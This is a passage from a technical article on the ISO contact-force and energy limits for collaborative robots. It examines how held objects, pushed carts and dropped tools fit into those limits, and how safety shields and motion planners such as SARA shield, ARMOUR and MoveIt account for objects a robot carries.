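The 5 J limit in the corridor's energy rule was invented. Real limits come from two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, is a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. ISO 10218-2 is the standard for building industrial robots into a workplace, and its second edition, from 2025, includes most of ISO/TS 15066. Together they cover a box in a gripper fairly well. They address a dropped tool mainly as a hazard to prevent, and they mostly don't cover a cart that a robot pushes along a corridor.

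### Four ways to share a workspace

ISO (2016) lists four collaborative methods, which a designer may combine. Under a *safety-rated monitored stop*, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared workspace. In *hand guiding*, the person steers the robot by hand. The third method is *speed and separation monitoring*. The fourth, *power and force limiting*, permits contact if force, pressure or energy stays below set limits. The 2025 edition keeps the last three as collaborative methods and moves the monitored stop to its list of general safety functions.

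Power and force limiting is the only method that sets numerical limits on how hard a contact may be, so it matters most once an object has hit someone.

### From the onset of pain to a speed limit

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the limits to older German recommendations and to a project at the University of Mainz. The Mainz researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, the resulting rule is that an unintended contact must not go beyond the onset of pain or cause any injury, however slight.

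ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes *transient contact*, in which the body part can recoil from the robot, from *quasi-static contact*, in which the robot can clamp the body part against something else. People tolerate a brief load better than a lasting one, so the transient limits are at least twice the quasi-static ones. For the back of the non-dominant hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives 280 N for the first half-second and 140 N after that.

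These definitions combine whether the body part can move away with how long the force lasts, although the two can vary independently. When a wrench falls on a foot, the foot cannot move away because the floor is underneath, but the impact is over almost at once. According to Thumm and colleagues, the final draft of the 2025 standard treats the two separately. In that draft, a contact is either constrained or unconstrained, and both kinds begin with a transient phase of half a second.

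A force limit does not tell a robot how fast it may move. For that, ISO/TS 15066 treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has mass $m_R$ and the body part $m_H$, and the spring, of stiffness $k$, stands for the tissue. Suppose the robot arrives at speed $v$ and the body part is at rest. The spring compresses, which slows the robot and speeds up the body part until both move at

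$$v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R+m_H}\,v.$$

At that moment the compression, and so the force, is at its peak. The kinetic energy that has disappeared since the start is now in the spring:

$$\Delta K = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}.$$

A spring that pushes with force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$. Setting this equal to $\Delta K$ at the highest permitted force $F_{\max}$ gives the speed limit:

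$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}.$$

The reduced mass $\mu$ is always smaller than either of the two masses. A heavy robot that strikes a free hand passes on little of its energy, because the hand quickly reaches the robot's speed. The 2024 draft gives the hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg, and ISO/TS 15066 gives the forearm 2 kg. Thighs, knees and lower legs count as 75 kg, the full body weight, because a standing person cannot pull them back.

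For the robot, the specification uses half the total mass of its moving parts, $M$, plus the payload $m_L$:

$$m_R = \frac{M}{2} + m_L.$$

The following speed limits are for the back of the hand, calculated from the 280 N limit and a tissue stiffness of 75 N/mm. The arm is hypothetical and has 20 kg of moving parts. For the clamped hand, $m_H$ is infinite, so $\mu$ equals the mass of whatever hits it.

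| What hits the hand | Mass | Limit, free hand | Limit, clamped hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with empty gripper | 10 kg | 1.36 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| Arm holding a 5 kg box | 15 kg | 1.35 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Free-rolling cart | 60 kg | 1.33 m/s | 0.13 m/s |

The object's mass makes almost no difference when the hand is free, but when the hand is clamped, the cart has to move at well under half the speed of the empty arm. Zanella and colleagues recommend using the infinite mass for clamping, and they point out that ISO/TS 15066 changes only the force limit, not the masses. A designer who follows the specification exactly could therefore miss much of the effect of a heavy load on a clamped hand.

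### Where the workpiece counts

The standards cover a carried object, which they call a workpiece, in a definition as well as in the formula. ISO/TS 15066 measures the *protective separation distance* from any moving hazardous part of the robot system. It describes the shared workspace as one where a person and "the robot system (including the workpiece)" can work at the same time. The natural reading is that the distance is measured from the front of a carried box, not from the gripper, as the clearance predicate for a tracked object also requires.

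In the collision model, the box counts as payload. This is sensible for anything that moves rigidly with the gripper, but less clear for a cart. The floor carries the cart's weight, so a designer might enter a payload of zero, even though the cart's inertia still contributes to the collision. Suppose a 40 kg robot pushes the 60 kg cart at 1 m/s into the leg of a standing person. With zero payload, the effective mass is 20 kg and the leg takes 7.9 J, compared with 80 kg and 19.4 J when the cart is included. If the robot lets go, the formula for the robot no longer includes the cart, and the designer has to apply the two-mass model to the cart separately.

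An object's shape affects the pressure it puts on the skin. The force limit for a small contact is the pressure limit times the contact area, $F_{\max} = A\,p_{\max}$, and Zanella and colleagues note that the tabulated forces assume an area of at most 1 cm². If the corner of a box touches the skin over 0.1 cm², the permitted force and speed fall to a tenth of their values at 1 cm², and the permitted energy falls to a hundredth. An arm may therefore have to move much more slowly with a chisel than with a sponge of the same weight.

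### What changed in 2025

This dependence on the task is the main idea behind the new edition of ISO 10218-2. ISO (2025) no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be collaborative. The *robot application* now consists of the robot system, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. The *robot system* consists only of the robot, its end-effector (the gripper or other tool at the end of the arm) and the equipment the end-effector needs. Because the workpiece has moved from the robot system to the robot application, a designer has to check which term a clause uses. The clause on assessing the risk of contact refers to moving parts of the application, so it covers the workpiece.

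Zanella and colleagues report that the contact limits moved unchanged into the new Annex M. That annex is informative, which in ISO's usage means guidance, while the annex on separation distances is normative and so is part of the requirements.

Clause 5.9.1, the general clause on end-effectors, applies when a gripper loses power or its grip. The European edition of the standard has an annex that matches clauses to the European Union's machinery directive. In ISO's table there, 5.9.1 is the only clause listed under the directive's heading on falling or ejected objects, and one of five under the heading on power supply failure, which requires that a machine not drop a piece it is holding. A designer could meet that requirement with a spring-closed gripper, which keeps its hold when the air pressure fails, though the spring does little to stop a greasy part from sliding out of the closed jaws.

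The standard covers a robot arm mounted on a mobile platform, but not the hazards created by the movement of that platform or of a driverless industrial truck carrying the robot. For example, it applies if an arm on a parked platform swings a crate into a colleague, but not if the platform drives and pushes the crate ahead of it. The standard also excludes service robots, consumer products, forklift trucks, inherently dangerous loads such as molten metal or acids, and any place open to the public or to non-working adults. It would therefore not apply in a hospital corridor in either case, because the public can enter it.

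Other standards cover these machines. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, ISO 13482 covers service robots, and ISO 25785-1 covers dynamically stable robots, which must keep balancing to stay upright. ISO's robotics committee has separate working groups for industrial mobile robots and dynamically stable ones. A humanoid that pushes a cart through a warehouse may therefore come under one document for its arms and another for its legs, even though the cart's motion depends on both arms and legs. The contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 do not apply to non-industrial robots, although the document suggests that its principles can be useful for them.

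ISO still lists ISO/TS 15066 as current, after a review in 2022, even though ISO 10218-2 has absorbed it. ISO has also marked it for revision, a stage that ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) dates to June 2025. An earlier attempt to revise it ended that February, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry for *ISO/PWI 15066*. The planned replacement is ISO/AWI 15066-1. *Collaborative Safety*, an entry from the German standards institute, DIN, says work on it started on 23 June 2025. The working title given there refers to physical contact with "robots or moving machine parts", so the replacement may cover more than robots.

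### Twelve joules, or thirty

A 1 kg tool that falls 1.2 m, roughly from waist height to the floor, lands at 4.9 m/s with 11.8 J of kinetic energy. The 60 kg cart has 1.9 J at 0.25 m/s and 30 J at 1 m/s. Thumm and colleagues use energy limits in their shield and take the limits for blunt contact from the 2024 draft: 0.11 J for the face, 0.49 J for the hand, 1.3 J for the lower arm, 1.5 J for the upper arm and 1.6 J for the chest.

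Comparing these limits directly with the object's energy would be misleading, because a body part that can move away absorbs only part of that energy. The next table gives that part, calculated with the two-mass model. Where something behind the body part keeps it from moving back, the figure is an upper bound.

| Impact | Object's energy | Energy passed on | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling tool, hand in mid-air | 11.8 J | 4.4 J | 0.49 J |
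| Falling tool, hand resting on a table | 11.8 J | up to 11.8 J | 0.49 J |
| Cart at 0.25 m/s, free hand | 1.9 J | 0.02 J | 0.49 J |
| Cart at 0.25 m/s, hand against a wall | 1.9 J | up to 1.9 J | 0.49 J |
| Cart at 1 m/s, free hand | 30 J | 0.3 J | 0.49 J |
| Cart at 1 m/s, chest against a wall | 30 J | up to 30 J | 1.6 J |

The cart may bump a free hand at walking pace and stay within the limit, even though it carries 60 times as much energy as the limit allows. With a wall behind the hand, the cart exceeds the limit even at a quarter of that speed. This supports the effort that Thumm and colleagues put into detecting clamping, but a shield that checks only for clamping by robot links will miss a hand clamped by a cart. The bump against a free hand may still lead to harm, because the cart keeps rolling with nearly all of its 30 J and may hit the person's legs next.

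In the model, recoil does not reduce the energy transferred to the legs. At 0.6 m/s, the speed in the earlier corridor example, the cart transfers 6 J to the shin of a standing person. At 1 m/s it transfers 16.7 J, ten times the chest limit, which is the highest of the five limits. A shin is bone under thin skin and is unlikely to tolerate more than a chest.

The result for the falling tool hardly depends on what it hits. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists an effective mass of 4.4 kg for the skull and forehead. With that mass, a tool falling the same 1.2 m onto someone's head would transfer 9.6 J, nearly 90 times the limit for the face. A 1 kg object reaches the hand's limit of 0.49 J after falling just 5 cm, so a robot that releases such a part a hand's breadth above someone's resting hand can exceed the limit.

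A dropped tool is most likely to land on a foot, but the body model of ISO/TS 15066 has no entry for the foot. Its 29 locations run from the forehead down to the shin and calf. One can use a limit for another part of the body instead, but the five limits above are all far below 11.8 J.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft report on machinery in general, would fill part of this gap. It gives limits for contact with every part of the body up to the shoulders. According to the catalogue's overview, the higher of its two levels for brief impacts allows 120 N and 1 J per cm² of contact area, for contacts that happen to the same person at most once a day. Stopping the tool's 11.8 J with no more than 120 N takes about 10 cm, and a foot on a floor does not compress that far. The tool would therefore fail this test too, if the test applied. It may not apply, because the draft covers moving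 parts of machinery, and it is debatable whether a tool is still part of the machine once it has left the gripper. The draft also excludes sharp surfaces and injuries from a later fall. ISO sent it back to the committee in October 2025.

These limits all mark pain or, at most, slight injury. Exceeding one 20-fold does not necessarily mean a broken bone, and a factory worker under the tool may well be wearing safety shoes. But the gap is too wide for small corrections to the model to close. Power and force limiting cannot make a 1.2 m drop acceptable, so the designer has to prevent the drop or keep people out from under the load.

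### How good are the formula and the limits?

The estimate of the robot's mass has drawn the most criticism. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how different readings of the specification affect risk assessment, calls the mass model simplified and inaccurate. The alternative is the *reflected mass*, the inertia that someone would feel when pushing on one point of the robot in one direction. For a unit vector $\mathbf{u}$ in the direction of contact and joint angles $\mathbf{q}$, it is

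$$m_{\mathbf{u}}(\mathbf{q}) = \big(\mathbf{u}^\top \Lambda_v^{-1}(\mathbf{q})\,\mathbf{u}\big)^{-1}, \qquad \Lambda^{-1} = J M^{-1} J^\top.$$

$M$ is the robot's joint-space inertia matrix, $J$ converts joint velocities into the velocity of the contact point, and $\Lambda_v^{-1}$ is the block of $\Lambda^{-1}$ for translation.

A door shows how far the two estimates can differ. A uniform 30 kg door feels like 10 kg if you push at its free edge, and like 40 kg if you push halfway to the hinges. Half the moving mass is 15 kg, which is too high at the edge and too low at the halfway point. A robot arm with one moving joint behaves the same way. Overestimating the mass slows the robot unnecessarily, and underestimating it lets the robot move too fast.

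The experimental evidence is also mixed. Zanella and colleagues cite measurements in which the formula was often too cautious but missed local hazards in certain arm positions. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) finds it conservative in most cases. Thumm and colleagues cite work by Kirschner and others showing that the calculation is wrong and that the reflected mass should replace it. That looks right for the arm. The choice of formula matters less for pushed or released objects, because a cart or falling tool that hits someone squarely acts with its own mass, whatever the arm's position was. For a held object, calculating the reflected mass requires the payload's mass, which a robot that picks up unfamiliar boxes may not know.

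*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* also objects that the specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and body part do not bounce apart, and calls this assumption highly conservative. Zanella and colleagues answer that any bounce comes after the force peaks. The peak occurs when both masses move at the same speed, and the derivation stops there, so the limit is the same whether or not they separate afterwards.

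Testers can measure force and pressure instead of relying on the formula. *Testing pressure and force in collaborative robot applications* (Sirris) notes that ISO/TS 15066 sets limits and calculation methods but gives no specific guidance on testing. ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) provides methods for recording force and pressure in an impact or a crush. It applies to professional service robots as well as industrial ones, and there is no obvious reason a tester couldn't roll a loaded cart into the measuring device. It does not cover friction, shearing or falling hazards.

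The pain limits are less certain than their two-digit precision suggests. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that pain began below the limits in ISO/TS 15066 and that the maximum bearable pain lay above them. Both that study and the specification use the third quartile of the measured thresholds. Three quarters of the people tested reach their own threshold at or below that value, so a robot at the limit would hurt most of them a little. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* adds that the 29 locations cover only small regions of the body and that most studies test pinching or clamping rather than impact. The Mainz volunteers were also healthy adults, so they represent people in a factory better than people in a hospital.

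Edges and points are a more serious problem on manipulated objects than on the robot itself, since a robot's maker can round off its links but not the things it picks up. Thumm and colleagues report that Kirschner and others tested edged and pointed shapes in constrained contact and found the ISO limits too high to prevent skin damage. A follow-up study of unconstrained contact found that critical skin injuries occurred only at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher. From these results, Thumm and colleagues take limits for clamped body parts of 0.02 J for an edge, 0.05 J for a wedge and 0.11 J for a sheet. For a free hand, they use 0.375 J, 2.0 J and 0.9 J respectively.

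Under the 0.02 J limit, a 60 kg cart with a hard metal edge could approach a person standing against a wall at no more than 2.6 cm/s. A 1 kg part with such an edge would reach the limit after falling 2 mm onto a resting hand. These limits are too strict for operating a robot, so the practical solution is to fit a bumper to the cart or a sheath to the blade.

The limits for a free hand allow a wedge 2.0 J but a blunt object only 0.49 J, because the blunt limits are based on pain in living volunteers and the sharp limits on skin damage. Thumm and colleagues assume that human skin resembles the dew claws used in the skin damage experiments. A designer who wants to avoid pain as well as cuts should use the lower value.

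The 2024 draft also offers a simpler option that counts any contact as safe if the robot moves below 0.25 m/s. Thumm and colleagues object that heavy robots exceed the force limits even at this speed and that the option suits only blunt shapes. The cart supports their objection, because its kinetic energy at 0.25 m/s is 1.9 J, which exceeds all five blunt-contact limits for a clamped body part.

### Hazards without a number

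Defenders of the standards can argue that designers still have duties where the standards set no limit. Both documents require a risk assessment, and ISO/TS 15066 gives a minimum list of hazards to consider, including sharp edges and protrusions on the workpiece, loss of the workpiece, ejected parts and people working under the robot. The specification also requires the designer to eliminate or safely control the risk of crushing a person's whole body between the robot system and part of a building. It lists carts among the things that people may trip over.

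The reply is sound but limited. The integrator, the company that installs the robot, cannot ignore a dropped casting just because no table gives a limit for it. ISO/TS 15066 also puts removing the hazard by design first, protective measures such as stopping or limiting speed second, and training, signs and protective equipment last. For a tool that might fall, a gripper that stays closed if it fails and a route that avoids people are better than any energy limit. A designer can write the route requirement as a formula such as "never hold an object above a person", which a shield can check without data on how hard an impact a foot can withstand.

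But a risk assessment requires the integrator to identify the tasks and the reasonably foreseeable hazards before the robot starts work. This is manageable for a cell that handles one type of casting all year. A warehouse robot, however, picks up whatever customers order, which may include both kitchen knives and bowling balls. The integrator cannot assess each item in advance, so the robot needs a general rule for unfamiliar objects, with a numerical limit that a program can check.

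## How can a safety shield check an object held firmly in the gripper?

The 2024 SARA shield (Safe Autonomous human-robot collaboration through Reachability Analysis) by Thumm and colleagues already checks numerical limits of this kind, but only for the robot's own links. As long as the grip holds, a designer can include a box in these checks by modeling it as an extra link. It has its own shape, weight and edges, and it can clamp a hand in places where the arm could not. A program also has to add and remove the link at the right moments.

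### One cycle of SARA shield

Like its 2022 predecessor, SARA shield checks a short step and the braking manoeuvre attached to it in every control cycle. The older shield rejected this combined motion if any link could touch any body part. SARA shield accepts a possible touch if the energy behind it is low enough. For link $i$ and body part $j$, it tests

$$\neg\text{contact}_{ij} \;\vee\; \big(\text{free}_{ij} \wedge T_i < T^{\text{free}}_{ij}\big) \;\vee\; \big(\neg\text{free}_{ij} \wedge T_i < T^{\text{clamp}}_{ij}\big).$$

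Here $\text{contact}_{ij}$ means the two occupancies overlap, and $\text{free}_{ij}$ means any contact would be unconstrained. $T_i$ is the kinetic energy behind the link, and the other two energies are the limits for free and clamped body parts.

Every pair has to pass in every time interval. Suppose an arm reaches down towards a table where someone is working. Early in the motion, the gripper could only bump the person's hand in mid-air, and the gripper's energy is below the limit for a free hand. Slightly later, the hand could be caught between the gripper and the table while the energy is still above the limit for a clamped hand. The shield then rejects the whole motion, even if braking would have brought the energy below the limit a moment later, and the robot follows the last fail-safe trajectory that passed.

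To classify a contact, the shield assumes that clamping is possible wherever the body part could reach a wall or table, or could touch two links at once. It then looks for grounds to rule clamping out. One is a gap wider than the body part, for which Thumm and colleagues use the 95th percentile of human measurements. Another is a link that is moving away from the surface. Checking the link's nearest point is not enough, because a turning link can have one end rising and the other falling. The shield therefore encloses each link in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, and calculates the lowest speed at which any point of it could be moving away:

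$$\check{v} = n^\top \dot{p} - (r + \ell)\,\lVert n \times \omega \rVert.$$

The capsule has length $\ell$ and radius $r$. One end of its axis moves with velocity $\dot{p}$, and the capsule turns with angular velocity $\omega$. The vector $n$ points straight out of the surface. If $\check{v}$ is positive, every point is moving away. The full version also allows for measurement errors and changes of speed within the interval. The designer can also list pairs of links that cannot pinch anyone because of how the robot is built.

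A robot might also press both of someone's hands against the table, one on top of the other. So if the occupancies of two body parts overlap, the shield adds a combined part with their total thickness and the lower of their clamping limits.

The energy behind link $i$ is

$$T_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\dot{q}^\top E_i\,B(q)\,E_i\,\dot{q},$$

where $q$ holds the joint angles, $B$ is the inertia matrix of the whole arm and $E_i$ sets the speeds of all joints beyond link $i$ to zero. A blow from the forearm therefore counts the motion of the shoulder and elbow but not the turning of the wrist. A blow from the gripper counts everything.

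### How much speed the check saves

Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stationary arm. They then simulated how far the arm would have got through a pick-and-place motion under different safety methods. The table gives the distance covered with a blunt gripper as a share of what the arm would cover at full speed.

| Method | Share of full-speed path |
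|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment before contact is possible | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| Speed limit based on reflected mass | 83.4% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

Distinguishing clamping from free contact accounts for about ten percentage points. With sharp end-effectors the result was almost the same, 92.5%, because most possible contacts were free. A run on the real arm gave similar figures, 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for stopping at the last moment, even though people might behave differently when they share a table with a moving robot than with a stationary one.

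Thumm and colleagues also had the arm collide 100 times with a device that measures clamping forces, covering four end-effector shapes and five body parts, and no force exceeded its limit. In a second test, the arm struck a pendulum weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kg, and they measured the energy transferred by how high the pendulum swung. The energy was always below the limit, and far below it at higher speeds, which they take as a hint that the collisions were not fully elastic. The pendulum test is therefore better evidence about the energy a person would receive than about the energy the robot had.

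*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) applies the same limits to a factory robot and finds a peak energy of 0.295 J for blunt, free contact, against a limit of 0.49 J for the hand. The analysis leaves out contact with the head. To meet the head limit as well, the robot would have to slow from 70% of its nominal speed to about 43% when someone is near. The analysis also treats contact with the lower body as unlikely, because the end-effector stays more than 0.9 m above the floor. That argument would be weaker if a 40 cm part hung from the gripper, because the part would reach down to about 0.5 m.

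### The held object as an extra link

In SARA shield's formulas, the index $i$ covers only the robot's links, so the shield checks a held object only if a designer adds the object as a link. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) changes how the shield predicts people's movements, using camera images and conformal prediction, a statistical method, but the check still compares body parts with robot links.

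Suppose a gripper holds a 0.6 m board by one end. The wrist moves forward at 0.3 m/s and turns at 1.5 rad/s, so that the board swings forward too. The tip then moves at

$$0.3 + 1.5 \times 0.6 = 1.2\ \text{m/s},$$

four times as fast as the wrist. If the arm brakes evenly over 0.3 s, the wrist travels 4.5 cm before it stops and the tip about 18 cm. A check that ends at the wrist misses most of this motion.

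To check the board, the shield needs its occupancy, the space the board could fill. One capsule around a board 20 cm wide and 2 cm thick must have a radius of 10 cm, so the shield would treat the board as a cylinder 20 cm thick. Five capsules side by side, each covering a strip 4 cm wide, need a radius of 2.2 cm. The radius must also allow for error in the board's position in the gripper. An error of 3° in its angle moves the tip by 3 cm, which is more than the board's thickness. The additional computation is small. SARA shield took 0.41 ms per check on average, and a control cycle on the real arm lasts 6 ms.

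The board also needs a mass and an inertia. If it weighs 2 kg, its centre moves at 0.75 m/s and its energy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(2)(0.75)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.06)(1.5)^2 = 0.63\ \text{J},$$

where 0.06 kg m² is its moment of inertia about its centre. This is above the hand's limit of 0.49 J for blunt contact before the energy of the arm is counted. A designer who enters the board as 2 kg located at the wrist gets only 0.09 J. The error also affects the other links. The board moves whenever the shoulder or elbow turns, so its mass adds to the energy behind a blow from the forearm.

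SARA shield stores a separate limit for each combination of link and body part, so the board can have the limits for an edge while the rest of the arm keeps the limits for blunt shapes. The limit for an edge that clamps a hand is 0.02 J. Energy grows with the square of speed, so even counting only the board's energy, the board would have to slow to 18% of its speed, or 5 cm/s at the wrist. Including the arm's energy would lower the permitted speed further. A robot that picks up unfamiliar objects would have to assume that each one has an edge unless it can recognise that the object is blunt. The strictest limit applies only while someone is close enough to be clamped.

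The shield also assumes that people do not actively move into a harmful contact, so the collision speed never exceeds the robot's own speed. This assumption is common for robot arms but harder to defend when the robot holds a board whose corner sticks out at eye level.

Accounting for clamping takes more work than the other changes. If the gripper is 20 cm above a table, the gap is wider than a hand and the shield rules out clamping, but a part hanging 17 cm below the gripper reduces the gap to 3 cm. A held object can also change the result of the test for links that move away. If the wrist rises at 0.3 m/s while turning at 1.5 rad/s, the formula for $\check{v}$ gives $0.3 - 0.6 \times 1.5 = -0.6$ m/s for the board, ignoring its radius, so the tip could be coming down on someone's hand while the wrist goes up.

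The designer must also recheck the list of links that cannot pinch anyone, because a long board can fold back against the forearm. A hand can also get caught between the board and a heavy crate, which isn't part of the arm or the fixed surroundings. The simplest remedy is to add heavy objects to the surroundings and update their positions when they move. When the robot sets the board down, it has to touch the table, so the shield can never rule out clamping during the last few centimetres. This is correct, because a hand on the table is in danger then.

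Finally, a load can make braking slower, because the motors may be too weak to stop a loaded arm as fast as the fail-safe trajectory requires. For example, a wrist motor that can produce 8 N m needs 5.9 N m just to hold the 2 kg board level. If the board is swinging downwards at 1.5 rad/s, stopping it within 0.1 s takes another 3.6 N m, but only 2.1 N m remain, so the stop takes about 0.17 s. If the shield has verified a stop in 0.1 s, its safety proof depends on a manoeuvre the robot cannot carry out.

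### Loads of uncertain weight

The exact weight of a held object is often unknown. *Can't Touch This* (Michaux, Holmes and colleagues, 2023) presents a planner called ARMOUR that needs only a range for each mass, centre of mass and moment of inertia. ARMOUR starts with a family of one-second trajectories that each end in a stop. It calculates, for all of them at once, the space the arm could sweep and the torques the motors might need, over every combination of values in the ranges. It then picks a trajectory that stays clear of all obstacles and within every motor's limits. The robot follows this trajectory for half a second while ARMOUR computes the next one. If ARMOUR finds none in time, the robot uses the remaining half second to brake.

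In the example with the 8 N m motor, ARMOUR would reject the 0.1 s stop while planning, because it accepts a braking manoeuvre only if the motors can carry it out with the most demanding load in the range.

The arm won't follow its plan perfectly when the load differs from the estimate, so ARMOUR adds a controller that keeps the error within a known bound. For each joint $j$, the angle differs from the plan by at most

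$$|e_j| \le \frac{1}{K_j}\sqrt{\frac{2V_M}{\sigma_m}},$$

where $K_j$ is a gain, $V_M$ is a threshold that the designer chooses and $\sigma_m$ is a lower bound on the arm's inertia. In the simulations, the bound was 0.0125 rad, or about 0.7°. An error of that size at the wrist moves the tip of a 0.6 m board by 7.5 mm. A tighter bound is possible but takes more torque, which leaves the planner fewer trajectories to choose from.

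Michaux and colleagues tested ARMOUR in 100 simulated scenes with 13 to 40 boxes as obstacles. Each link's mass could differ from its nominal value by 3%. The arm reached the goal in 92 scenes, stopped safely in the other eight and never crashed. CHOMP, a widely used planner without such guarantees, reached 87 goals and crashed 13 times, even though it had the exact masses. In seven scenes designed to be hard, ARMOUR with a good source of waypoints reached six goals and stopped safely in the seventh, while CHOMP crashed in all seven.

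The evidence for held objects is weaker. The simulated arm had no gripper. On a real arm, the team fixed a 2 lb (0.9 kg) dumbbell rigidly to the gripper, included its shape in the collision checks and allowed its mass to vary by 3%, or about 27 g. The robot moved it safely between obstacles, but the reported result is a video demonstration with no count of trials. The team also treated the dumbbell as a point mass. This is reasonable for a compact object, but for the board held at one end it would underestimate the resistance to turning by a quarter, far more than the 3% margin covers.

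A box that might weigh anything up to 5 kg would need a much wider range, and ARMOUR might then find only slow trajectories or none. A robot can narrow the range by lifting the box slightly and measuring the load at its wrist, but it has to plan that first lift with the wide range. This version of ARMOUR also requires obstacles to stand still, so it doesn't yet handle people, though Michaux and colleagues note that a broader definition of safety would allow for moving obstacles. SARA shield handles people but doesn't currently handle uncertain loads.

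*Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties* (2026) comes closer to combining the two, but with a weaker guarantee. The user sets the highest acceptable probability of a collision over the whole task and estimates the maximum number of planning cycles. The method uses these to calculate how much risk is allowed in each cycle. The bound no longer holds if the task takes more cycles than the user estimated. In a trial on a real arm with an off-centre payload, the robot planned a path around a person's arms to reach its target.

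All of these methods depend on features specific to robot arms. In *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) observe that general-purpose tools are hard to apply directly to arms, and that their safety methods tend to exploit a chain of joints, swept volumes, simple shapes and braking manoeuvres. All four remain available when the arm holds an object rigidly.

### When the object becomes part of the robot

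Ordinary motion planners have treated held objects as part of the robot for years. In MoveIt, open-source planning software for robot arms, every object is either in the world or attached to a robot link, and PickNik's *Interacting with the Planning Scene*, the guide to the commercial version, states that it can never be both. To pick up a box, the program removes it from the world and then attaches it to the hand, as MoveIt's *Planning Scene ROS API* shows. To put the box down, it reverses these steps. cuRobo, a planner that runs on graphics processors, also moves a held object from the world to the robot. According to cuRobo's *Block Stacking*, it fills the object with spheres, adds them to the model of the robot and switches off the original obstacle.

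Since the fingers have to touch the box, the planner also needs a list of permitted contacts, which MoveIt calls the allowed collision matrix. MoveIt's *Planning Scene* explains that the checker reports no collision for any pair on the list, even if the two overlap. An attached object can have its own list of links that may touch it, typically the palm and the fingers. These lists work like the exceptions in a temporal-logic rule, and they can also be too broad. If a program permits contact between the gripper and a mug for the grasp and never withdraws the permission, the planner may later drive the gripper into the mug.

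The switch between world and robot has to happen at the right time. There are four ways to get it wrong.

| Mistake | What the planner assumes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attached too early | The object is already in the gripper | The gripper knocks over the real object, which is still on the table |
| Attached too late | The object is still on the table | The arm swings the held object into something |
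| Detached too early | The object has stopped moving | The arm swings the held object into something |
| Detached too late | The object is still in the gripper | The arm sweeps the object off the table |

In NVIDIA's *Tutorial for Pick and Place using cuMotion with Perception*, the program attaches the object to the robot's collision model only after the robot has lifted it, so nothing checks whether the object hits the shelf above during the lift. The tutorial warns that its obstacle avoidance is not a safety function. PickNik offers a better alternative. Its plan includes a stage that attaches the object at the moment of the grasp, so the planner checks the rest of the motion with the object included.

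Software can also cause timing errors, because MoveIt lets a program send a change and carry on before the change has taken effect. If the change takes 0.1 s, the tip of the board in the earlier example moves 12 cm in that time. In MoveIt Pro, a command to detach an object that is not attached does nothing and reports success, so a program that misspells the object's name will continue as if it had released the object. PickNik is stricter about permitted contacts. A rule with an unknown name fails, because PickNik considers silently doing nothing unacceptable there.

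Some planners cannot attach an object while running. According to an answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *Attached obstacles and collision avoidance with Lula RMPflow*, RMPflow had this limitation. The workaround was to write a second robot description that included the object and start a new instance of the planner with it.

From the first touch until the grip is secure, it is uncertain whether the object will move with the hand or stay on the table, so "never both" is the wrong rule for a shield during this switch. It is safer to check both possibilities, using one copy of the object attached to the gripper and one at rest in the world, with contact permitted between the two copies. The same applies in reverse at release. This makes the shield unnecessarily cautious for a second or so, but the object is never missing from the check.

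### Limits that depend on what the robot holds

Shape and weight don't capture everything that makes an object dangerous. A cup of water and a dry sponge may have the same size and weight, but only the cup should stay away from a laptop. In temporal logic, such a rule is easy to write:

$$\mathcal{G}\,\big(\text{held}_{\text{cup}} \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{above}(\text{cup}, \text{laptop})\big).$$

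But somebody has to think of that rule, and of the corresponding rules for candles, knives and everything else. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a large language model, GPT-4o, to generate these rules. The system builds a labelled 3D map of the scene from camera images. For each object in the scene, it asks GPT-4o whether the held object must stay out of certain places, such as above or around that object, and whether the robot should approach that object with extra caution. It also asks whether the robot may rotate the held object.

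A control barrier function then turns the answers into limits on the arm's motion. When the robot carries a cup near a laptop, the system draws a smooth shape around the laptop, extends it upwards beyond the robot's reach and keeps the end-effector outside it. Let $h$ be zero at the boundary of this shape and positive outside. Normally, $h$ may fall at a rate of up to $h^2$. With extra caution, the limit in one demonstration was $h^2/4$, so the robot could approach the boundary at only a quarter of the normal maximum speed from the same position. The filter penalises tilting the cup but does not forbid it, because a strict limit on rotation could leave the robot with no permitted motion.

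Brunke and colleagues tested the filter on commands from a person steering a real arm. The table shows the share of time the arm violated at least one constraint in four of the eight combinations they tried.

| Held object | Nearby objects | No filter | Collision filter only | Full filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge | Books | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water | Books | 70% | 65% | 0% |
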